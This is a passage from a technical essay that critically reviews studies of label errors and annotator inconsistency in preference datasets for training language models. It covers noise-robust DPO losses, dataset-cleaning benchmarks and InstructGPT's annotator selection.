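Plain mistakes make up only 2% of the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, but few would be in that group anyway. If a label is obviously wrong, three careful people will agree that it is, and the pair will be among the 25% in which they preferred the rejected answer. Yeh and colleagues don't break down that 25%, so plain mistakes could make up anywhere from a few percent to nearly a quarter of the dataset.

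The labels in the next three rows of the table may not be mistakes. The crowdworker who asked about San Diego may like Lego, in which case her label was right for her. It is still a poor training signal, because the reward model has no information about her tastes. It will learn to score Legoland recommendations highly for everyone or, after enough conflicting labels, no differently from the alternatives. Better annotators wouldn't help much here, because the prompt would need to include more information about the user.

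Some prompts could hardly produce a useful label. Yeh and colleagues found greetings in the data, and a request for the model to guess the user's eye colour. Bad answers from early in a conversation also stay in the prompt for later answers. In the burglary example, the assistant had already explained how to pick a lock with a paperclip before the crowdworker chose between the two final answers.

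### Why flipping the label cannot repair a bad pair

If an annotator clicked on the worse of two answers, a developer can repair the pair by swapping the labels. This doesn't work for the burglary pair because both answers give advice on burglary. The chosen answer suggests going when the neighbours are away for a long time, and the rejected one recommends keeping very quiet. Either labelling trains the reward model to score one of these answers higher relative to the other. An answer that tells the user not to rob anyone should score higher than both, but it isn't in the pair, so neither labelling trains the reward model to prefer it.

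The problem is general, because only the difference between the two rewards enters the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log sigmoid(2 − 1) = −log sigmoid(−8 − (−9)) = 0.31

A reward model that scores both answers high incurs the same loss as one that scores both low, if the gap between the two scores is the same. DPO has the same limitation.

When both answers in a pair are bad, a developer has to change the pair itself. She can discard it, but discarding all such pairs would remove a quarter of the data if the sample of 160 is typical. She can also have someone write a proper refusal and pair it with each bad answer, or rate every answer separately for harm. All of these require her to know which pairs are bad, and she can't learn that from a form that offers only "A is better" and "B is better". Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend adding "both are good" and "both are bad" as options.

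### Estimates of error in safety datasets

Relabelling by hand is slow, so Zhu and colleagues used an algorithm to look for label errors in 11 datasets for training harmless models. The algorithm estimates how many errors a dataset contains, then flags up to that many texts, starting with those whose labels agree least with the labels of similar texts. By this method, an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong, with rates from 2.2% for obscenity in online comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. Seven of the 11 datasets use the same collection of about two million comments, called Civil Comments, with a different label in each, such as insult or threat.

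The way Zhu and colleagues prepared the data probably inflated the two highest estimates. Anthropic's harmlessness labels record which of two conversations is less harmful, not whether either is acceptable. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even though both might be harmful. They acknowledge that this created errors. They estimate that, before cleaning, a truly harmless conversation and a truly harmful one had the same 50.2% chance of carrying a given label, so the split labels contained no information about whether a conversation was harmful.

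The second-highest estimate, 12.4%, is for conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Zhu and colleagues cut these long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the whole conversation's label. One of the "errors" they list is an exchange in which the user wants help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. It was labelled "harmful", presumably because of something said later. Without the two Anthropic datasets, the average falls to about 4.5%.

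Zhu and colleagues also had in-house annotators check one label, toxicity, on 1,000 comments from Civil Comments that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. The annotators found 604 errors, 415 of them among the flagged comments. A developer who accepted all 1,000 of the algorithm's corrections would have fixed 415 labels and introduced 585 errors.

The other 189 errors are more worrying because they were in comments that the algorithm had not flagged. Such comments make up 95% of the dataset. If 19% of their labels are wrong, then about 20% of all toxicity labels are wrong, four times the algorithm's estimate of 4.8%, and the algorithm finds only a tenth of the errors. Zhu and colleagues report a hit rate of 69%, but half of the comments in their sample were flagged, compared with 5% in the dataset.

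I would not rely much on the 20% either, because some of it may come from how Zhu and colleagues defined "toxic". They counted a comment as toxic once about 30% of the original raters had called it toxic. If a third of raters objected to a comment, it was labelled toxic, and an in-house annotator who agreed with the other two-thirds would appear to have found an error.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

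Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether annotators were consistent with themselves in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

They first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. A small language model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, and two prompts counted as similar if their lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical texts have a similarity of 1). The lower threshold was necessary because nobody in PluriHarms saw the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores were 15 or more points apart, as they were in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

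Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, all but one of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. An annotator does not contradict herself by giving different scores to different answers to the same question. The 19.9% is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. An appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, and the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of her pairs.

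The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. One person, for instance, gave 87 and 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next.

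The researchers acknowledge that these classifications rest on their own reading of each case. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and arbitrary scores for these are unlikely to do a model much harm. Only four cases involved moral or political values, which is little support for the paper's larger claim that people lack stable preferences on the value judgements that matter most for alignment.

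PluriHarms is better evidence on that point because all of its ratings concern harm. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by most of the annotators. In four of the seven, the prompts differed in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils, so a 15-point gap between their ratings is reasonable. After allowing for such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 11.6% of the 673 pairs of ratings as strongly inconsistent. For the three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

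Whether two prompts are equivalent is itself open to dispute. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two prompts that asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The annotators as a group also rated the first prompt 15 points higher, perhaps because it included the words "ignoring alarms", so the apparent contradiction may partly reflect a difference between the prompts. On a pair of innocuous questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

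### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm differently?

Random contradictions would matter less if they cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't, using a second measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

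where each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings within a theme vary as much as her ratings in general.

The more consistent annotators, those with ratios below the median, rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. This figure is the difference between the two groups, though the paper's abstract describes it as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points, because the more consistent half is already included in it.

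There was a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between an annotator's inconsistency ratio and her mean harm rating, part of which could come from the scale's upper limit of 100. Suppose two equally careful annotators rank ten prompts in the same order, and both rate five harmless ones 0. The lenient annotator rates the other five, all about violence, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The strict one would rate each of these 40 points higher, but the limit leaves her with one 90 and four 100s. Her ratings on violence hardly vary, while the harmless prompts keep her overall variance high, so her ratio is less than 0.01, compared with about 0.17 for the lenient annotator.

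Ghafouri and colleagues divide by each annotator's variance because annotators use the scale differently, but as the example shows, this does not remove the ceiling effect. Recalculating the correlation without the ratings near 100 would show how much of it remains. The ratio also penalises discernment, because an annotator who separates mild from severe prompts within a theme gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all 95.

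Ghafouri and colleagues simulated the effect on training labels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. According to the main text, leaving out the high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. According to an appendix, 17 prompts flip if only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip if only the less consistent half does. In a set of about 150 prompts, 18.6% would be 28, the sum of these two counts. If the figure is that sum, removing inconsistent annotators flips about 11% of labels. Removing a random half would probably also flip some borderline prompts, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

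Whichever figure is right, whether a prompt counts as harmful can depend on who sits on a small panel. The study does not show that the stricter labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train any models, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

### Training, pay and working conditions

If better-trained annotators give different labels, some of the unreliability should be avoidable. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), two groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and similar subjects. The experts were highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the others were outside annotators from the general public. Both groups could call two answers equally good.

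The outside annotators and the experts gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other a tie, so most disagreements were about whether there was a difference at all. When Yan and colleagues counted only pairs with a winner, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. These figures imply that when both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about 92% of the time.

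Many preference forms don't allow ties. If everyone who saw a tie had been made to choose at random, the two groups would have disagreed on roughly 26% of pairs, close to the 27% on which InstructGPT's contractors disagreed. The match may be a coincidence, since the prompts and annotators were different, but it suggests that forcing a choice can make a mild difference in judgement look like a high error rate.

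The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the experts also had more education and a different relationship with the company. It also doesn't show that the experts were right whenever the groups disagreed.

Low pay and time pressure plausibly cause errors, but the evidence here is indirect. According to Zhu and colleagues, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Civil Comments, paid 1.5 cents per judgement. An annotator who made all seven judgements on each comment, and received all of the money, would have had to finish a comment every 25 seconds to earn $15 an hour. That leaves little time to think about an ambiguous comment, but we can't tell from the price alone how many labels were wrong as a result.

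Ghafouri and colleagues also mention that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they did not measure this. They have some evidence that careless individuals are not the whole explanation. Among 97 PluriHarms annotators, age, income, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. About half of the remaining variance lay between harm themes and only about 11% between annotators, a share that should be larger if a few tired or inattentive people were responsible. However, this comparison would not detect fatigue that affected everyone equally, and themes that mix mild and severe prompts would produce high ratios even if every annotator were alert and careful.

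Measuring these effects properly would require randomly assigning annotators to different pay rates, deadlines or shift lengths, then comparing their labels with those of experts and with their own answers to repeated items. None of these four studies did this. Press reports about low pay or exhausting shifts can't replace such an experiment, because they don't measure how many labels are wrong under those conditions.

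Undisclosed chatbot use would be harder to detect than haste. An annotator who pastes every pair into a chatbot may do well on hidden test items, which usually have clear answers, even though her labels reflect the chatbot's preferences. Her labels might not be suspiciously consistent either. Yeh and colleagues cite evidence that when two answers differ only subtly, GPT-4 can choose each about half the time over repeated trials, so her labels on close calls would vary much as a person's do.

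## How much label error does training tolerate?

A dataset in which 20% of the labels are wrong can produce a good model or a bad one, depending on how the errors are distributed. If annotators are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair of answers, the wrong labels weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. If the errors favour one kind of answer, the model learns to produce that kind of answer, and collecting more labels with the same bias only reinforces this tendency.

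### Random errors

Suppose that a share p of careful people would prefer answer A, the accurate reply about the neighbour with schizophrenia, to answer B. Annotators also click on the wrong answer with probability e, whichever one they prefer. A label then names A either because the annotator preferred A and clicked correctly or because she preferred B and slipped:

recorded share for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

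If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Subtracting ½ from both sides of the equation for the recorded share shows that the reward model still ranks A first for any e below ½:

recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

| Share of labels flipped | Recorded share for A (true share 0.90) | Learned reward gap | Labels needed on a close call, compared with no errors |
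|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6 times |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 times |

The last column is for pairs on which people are almost evenly divided. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if flipped labels make the margin five times narrower, detecting it takes 25 times as many labels. We should therefore expect random errors to do little damage when they are rare and a great deal as the error rate approaches one half.

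Flips shrink the gap most when the preference is strong. With e at 0.2, no recorded share can exceed 0.8, so no gap can exceed 1.39. An answer that 99% of people would reject should trail by 4.60 but trails by only 1.35, not much more than an answer that 90% would reject. If the first answer helps with a burglary and the second is only curt, the reward model has lost most of the difference between their scores.

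### Systematic errors

Now suppose that nobody clicks by mistake, but 74% of annotators choose B because they have learned from films that people with schizophrenia are dangerous. A majority of three annotators picks B 83% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it more than 99% of the time. If the errors were random instead and each label had a 74% chance of being A, a majority of 25 would pick A just as often.

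A low overall error rate does not protect a model if the errors are concentrated. If annotators mislabel 2% of the pairs in nine-tenths of a dataset and 80% in the remaining tenth, their overall error rate is about 10%, but the model will learn the wrong ranking in that tenth. People who deliberately mislabel pairs on one topic can have the same effect.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured how strongly DPO picks up a bias that annotators share. They signed the answers in UltraFeedback with first names that suggest a gender and a race, then simulated 60 annotators who favoured some of the names. The average bias was about 1.0 on the reward scale, enough for an annotator to choose the favoured name 73% of the time between equally good answers. DPO raised the share of answers signed with a woman's name from 50% to 96% in a small Qwen model, and from 47% to 97% in a Llama model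 with 8 billion parameters.

DPO amplifies the bias because its ideal solution multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(reward/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, a reward bias of 1.0 would multiply the odds by about 22,000 if training reached that solution.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone cannot reveal a bias that all annotators share. If every annotator's bias towards a feature rises by c and the feature's true value falls by c, the probability of every vote stays the same. A developer therefore needs information other than the votes to tell whether people choose long answers because length is useful or because they are biased towards it.

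### Experiments with flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added known amounts of error to preference labels. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its rankings as the truth. A smaller language model, T5-Large, wrote eight answers to each prompt, making four pairs. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, then trained T5-Large on them with DPO. They ran the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with 5 to 10 runs per condition. They measured the win rate, which is how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's answer to one from the same model before preference training.

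Below 30% error, each extra 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, an extra 10 points could lower it by 20 to 30. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong, and hurt only when the labels were completely random. This is roughly the pattern the formula predicts. The often-quoted finding that 10 points of error can lower the win rate by 30 points comes from error rates above 40%, though the paper's abstract doesn't mention that condition.

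Gao and colleagues introduced errors in three ways: flipping labels at random, flipping them more often when two answers had similar rewards, and adding random amounts to the rewards before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, and the researchers conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. But in all three, every pair was more likely to get a correct label than a wrong one, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic error.

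In the experiment by Shen and colleagues from the same year, reward models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped. Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so if the peak was 70%, keeping 79% of it means an accuracy of 55% and a loss of about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing. The 79% figure came from Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data, where models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters kept about 90%, so the larger model was not necessarily more robust.

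A reward model's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap, but the result of reinforcement learning does. With β at 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the ideal model's odds of producing A rather than B by 9, whereas a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy and train noticeably different language models.

Flipped labels improved calibration on UltraFeedback, but they can also worsen it by making a reward model underconfident. If 90% of careful people prefer response A to response B, a reward model that perfectly fits a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped gives A only a 74% chance of being preferred.

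Both experiments used models that are now old and small. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested somewhat newer ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, but their design differs too much for the study to count as a replication. They used a statistical model to choose which labels to flip based on features such as the answers' length, so some kinds of pair were far more likely to be mislabelled than others.

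With ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% cut Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its starting model from 63% to 56%. Mistral-7B's win rate was already below 50% with 20% flipped, and fell to 35% with 40% flipped. The drop was larger for Pythia-1B, a small model trained on a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected answers differ sharply. Flipping 10% of the labels cut its win rate from 87% to 34%, although it still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy is measured on existing answers, so it can stay high even when the model's own answers get worse.

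These results suggest that errors concentrated on certain pairs can do much more harm than the 2024 experiments imply. The exact figures are less reliable. On UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B's win rate fell from 67% to 56% as the share of flipped labels rose to 20%, then recovered to about 64% when 40% were flipped. The additional errors are unlikely to have helped, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

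### Changing the loss

If a developer knows roughly how often annotators slip, she can allow for it in the loss. Let s be the probability that the language model currently implies for the recorded winner, which is the sigmoid in the DPO formula. The ordinary loss is −log s. Label smoothing treats each label as only probably right:

smoothed loss = −(1 − e) log s − e log(1 − s)

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for reward models. The DPO version is called cDPO. For a single label, the loss is lowest at s = 1 − e. If e is 0.2, training pushes the model's confidence in the label no higher than 80%, which discourages it from memorising a wrong label.

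Label smoothing doesn't undo the shrinkage that random flips cause. If 74% of the labels on similar pairs favour A, the smoothed target is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or 0.644, and the reward gap shrinks further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

The unbiased loss, used in a method called rDPO, subtracts the loss for the opposite label:

unbiased loss = [−(1 − e) log s + e log(1 − s)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let L(A) be the ordinary loss for a label that names A and L(B) the loss for one that names B. If A is the correct label, annotators record A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. Before the division, the average is

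(1 − e)[(1 − e)L(A) − eL(B)] + e[(1 − e)L(B) − eL(A)] = (1 − 2e)L(A)

The terms in L(B) cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves the loss that clean labels would have given. In our example, the target becomes (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, the true share.

The correction is right only on average over many labels. For any one pair, the unbiased loss keeps falling as s approaches 1, so a model that trains for too long can become far too confident in each label, including the wrong ones. The developer also has to know e, and the division magnifies chance variation as e nears ½.

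Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers leads to yet another loss:

−log[(1 − e)s + e(1 − s)]

Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO, which replaces the fixed e with a separate estimate for each pair. They compare the methods by how strongly each label influences the language model. The table shows the results of their formulas with e set to 0.2.

| Loss | Pull when the model gives the recorded winner 90% | Pull when it gives the recorded winner 10% |
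|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Unbiased loss (rDPO) | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| FA-DPO | 0.07 | 0.21 |

A negative pull means that training on the label lowers the model's confidence in the recorded winner. FA-DPO reduces the damage most when the label is wrong and the model has low confidence in the recorded winner, but it also slows learning when the label is right and the model's confidence is mistakenly low.

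Label smoothing and the unbiased loss, which both assume the same error rate for every pair, gave mixed results in Xu and colleagues' tests. With Pythia-1B on the Anthropic data and 10% of labels flipped, label smoothing raised the win rate from 34% to 57% and the unbiased loss raised it to 83%. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, neither beat ordinary DPO. The flips in these tests did not fit the assumption of a uniform error rate, but real annotation errors probably don't either.

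### Estimating which labels to trust

FA-DPO uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each pair of answers is mislabeled, based on the answers' lengths, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the model's implicit rewards for them. Training first fits this error model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model. A pair with an estimated error probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50%, training favors the answer labeled as worse.

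With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 56% to 68.5%. But FA-DPO models label errors with a logistic model, and the researchers also used a logistic model, with length among its inputs, to choose which labels to flip. They made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only length as an input, but its model still had the right general form for these errors. On UltraFeedback without added flips, Pythia-1B's win rate was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with ordinary DPO.

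FA-DPO also depends on the language model already ranking most answers well, and the proof that its error estimates converge assumes this. If most annotators prefer confident but false answers, the model may learn that preference first, and FA-DPO could then treat the few correct labels as errors.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues look for unreliable annotators instead. Their method, RGPO, estimates how reliable the annotations are, infers the most likely correct label, and gives more weight in training to pairs that annotators agree on. They report that it outperforms widely used methods. RGPO should help with scattered mistakes but, like Dawid and Skene's model, it has no obvious way to detect a mistake that nearly every annotator makes. Annotators agree most on such labels, so RGPO would give them the most weight.

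BA-DPO addresses shared bias, but the developer has to name the bias first. For a feature such as length, it adds a term for each annotator inside the sigmoid:

P(annotator k prefers A) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + θ_k(d_A − d_B))

Here d is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is the annotator's lean towards it. If an annotator leans towards longer answers, the language model learns less when she chooses the longer of two answers, because her lean explains part of the choice, and more when she chooses the shorter one.

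Because votes don't determine the average lean, the developer has to decide how often the trained model should show the feature. By default, BA-DPO targets the model's rate before preference training. In the experiment with signed answers, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO caused, with no loss in quality as measured by a reward model. The default would also have preserved an existing skew if, for example, the starting model had signed 90% of its answers with men's names.

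Ferrara and colleagues also tested the method on MultiPref, which has about 31,000 judgements by 227 real annotators. DPO made the small Qwen model's answers 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one), and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, since some questions need longer answers. Features that the developer doesn't name remain uncorrected. When the researchers applied another method's length correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, higher than under DPO.

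### Removing or relabelling suspicious pairs

A developer can clean the dataset before training instead of changing the loss. This means deciding which pairs to distrust, then removing them or swapping their labels.

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic preference pairs and averaged how much higher the models scored each chosen answer than the rejected one. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, although the models had been trained on those labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the pairs in the group with the highest averages and on only 16% in the group with the lowest. In one pair, the annotator had chosen "That's a tough one" over detailed advice on studying for a test.

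A reward model trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, but after the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs, the same data worked about as well as normal data. They then trained Llama-2-7B by RLHF with the labels of the lowest-gap pairs swapped, and used GPT-4-turbo to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. On 100 harmful prompts, GPT-4-turbo preferred the swapped-label model 66 times and the original-label model 10 times. On helpfulness prompts, each model won 20 times and the rest were ties.

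Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, remove pairs in which the two rewards are close, whichever answer won. One reason not to collect more labels for these pairs instead is the number needed. By their calculation, it takes 97 labels to estimate the true share of annotators who prefer one answer to within ten percentage points when a pair is evenly balanced. They report that this filtering improved alignment for three models. It may remove ambiguous pairs effectively, but it keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one, even though such a gap suggests the label is wrong.

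Gao and colleagues found the same limitation when they removed close pairs from their corrupted datasets. Filtering helped when most errors were in close pairs, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help with random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. Very aggressive filtering made results worse in every condition. The filter also used the reward model that had defined the correct labels. Real developers don't have such a model, so they should expect smaller gains.

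### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. They applied each to four datasets: Anthropic's, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (answers to harmful prompts, labelled by people and AI together) and HelpSteer2 (human labels). They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score the resulting models' answers.

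Two methods used GPT-4o to score both answers and flagged a label as suspect if the rejected answer scored higher. Two others trained reward models on the dataset and flagged the pairs with the smallest gaps in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. Four more used six public reward models and flagged a label if the models voted against it, either by a majority or unanimously, depending on the method.

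The other five did not look for wrong labels directly. Two used automatic topic tags to keep 6,000 complex or diverse prompts. Three measured how much the prompt helped a language model predict the chosen answer, either on its own or compared with the rejected answer.

| Method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
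| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
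| Complex prompts, keep | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Diverse prompts, keep | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prompt helps little with chosen answer, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Prompt helps chosen and rejected answers differently, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Prompt helps chosen and rejected answers differently, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Only one method, removing pairs by majority vote, raised it on all four datasets. On UltraFeedback, no method raised the reward much, and ten of the 13 lowered it.

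Removing pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. Five methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The largest difference was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing pairs by majority vote raised the reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping their labels lowered it to 3.18. Flipping cannot help when both answers are bad, as with the burglary pair. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many vague prompts and bare greetings. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them created new errors.

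Flipping labels by vote raised the reward on Anthropic's data, which fits Wang and colleagues' success with the same dataset. But flipping by reward gap, the method closest to theirs, lowered the reward from 6.00 to 5.25. The two studies used different base models and training algorithms, and either difference could explain the conflict.

In the PKU-SafeRLHF column, removing the pairs that all six reward models flagged as mislabelled cut the reward to 3.27, about as much as flipping them did. This drop is hard to explain whether the pairs were bad or correctly labelled. Majority voting removes all of these pairs and others, yet it gave the best result in the table. Two other reward models also scored the unanimous-vote version well below the uncleaned one, so the drop is probably not a scoring error. A training run may have gone badly.

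The table gives one figure per condition and does not show how much repeated runs would vary. A test in which Yeh and Li removed the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with the lowest reward gaps gives some idea of this variation. Removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data gave rewards of 6.00, 6.48, 5.88 and 5.87. They conclude that removing 20–30% is usually best, but the isolated peak at 20% could be chance. The main table also reports these methods at whichever percentage worked best, which biases the comparison in their favor.

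The advantage of majority-vote removal is better supported because it recurred under other conditions. Removal raised the reward in 30 of 32 cases across eight training algorithms and four datasets. With four other base models, it raised the reward every time on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Those two datasets may contain fewer pairs worth removing.

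### Can models check the labels?

Yeh and Li suggest that several judges work better than one because of how they handle pairs in which both answers are harmful. On their account, a single judge has to guess and so keeps about half of these pairs, whereas a committee splits and is more likely to remove them. But if six models guess independently, at least four vote against the label only 34% of the time, so a majority vote would keep more of these pairs than a single judge would. The committee may have done better because its models were more accurate or because their guesses were not independent.

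Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are correct, so Yeh and Li could not count how many errors each method found or how many good pairs it discarded. Instead, they evaluated the language models trained on the cleaned data, mostly using reward models. If reward models share a bias toward long answers, a committee of them will remove pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. The language model will then write longer answers, and another reward model will score them higher. One of the two extra reward models they used to check their results has the same developer and design as a committee member.

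GPT-4o also compared answers to 200 prompts, but ties counted in favour of the cleaned data. On UltraFeedback every method scored above 50% by this measure, including the ten that lowered the average reward. People checked only 50 comparisons, all on Anthropic's data, and the paper calls their agreement with GPT-4o high without giving the figure.

With a set of labels that people have verified independently, researchers could count the errors each method finds and the good pairs it discards. Yeh and Li propose building such a set. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest using a few trusted annotators to estimate the bias that the others share. Either sample could be much smaller than the training set, but its annotators must not have the bias they are supposed to detect.

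## Does better annotation improve instruction following?

OpenAI chose its annotators for InstructGPT carefully, but it didn't train a second model on careless labels for comparison. InstructGPT therefore doesn't prove that careful annotation makes a model follow instructions, though people often cite it as proof. Later studies of demonstrations come closer to that comparison, but most of them also changed something besides label quality.

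### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates for the annotation work by having them flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to delicate prompts, and say which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on the first two tasks and an average mark of 6 out of 7 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. They trained the people they hired, gave them detailed written instructions and let them ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

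The demonstrations were relatively simple. Contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of the demonstration prompts themselves, because few customers were sending GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. Half of their demonstrations for these prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. The rankings relied mainly on customers' prompts, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor to save money.

It is unclear how much the screening helped. Contractors who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, while the screened group agreed on 72.6%. The test was meant to find people who notice sensitive content, and it may have done so without making the rankings more consistent. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did, so this preference does not depend on the annotators who supplied the training data.

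People's preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over the far larger GPT-3 was only one of the results. The table gives the others.

| Behaviour | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Overall preference, both at 175 billion parameters | Preferred 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples |
| Explicit constraints, such as a length limit | Followed more often |
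| Invented information in closed tasks | 21% of answers, against 41% |
| TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions | Small but significant improvement, except that the 1.3-billion version did slightly worse |
| Toxicity when the prompt asks for respect | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| Toxicity without that request | Similar |
| Toxicity when the prompt asks for it | Much more toxic |
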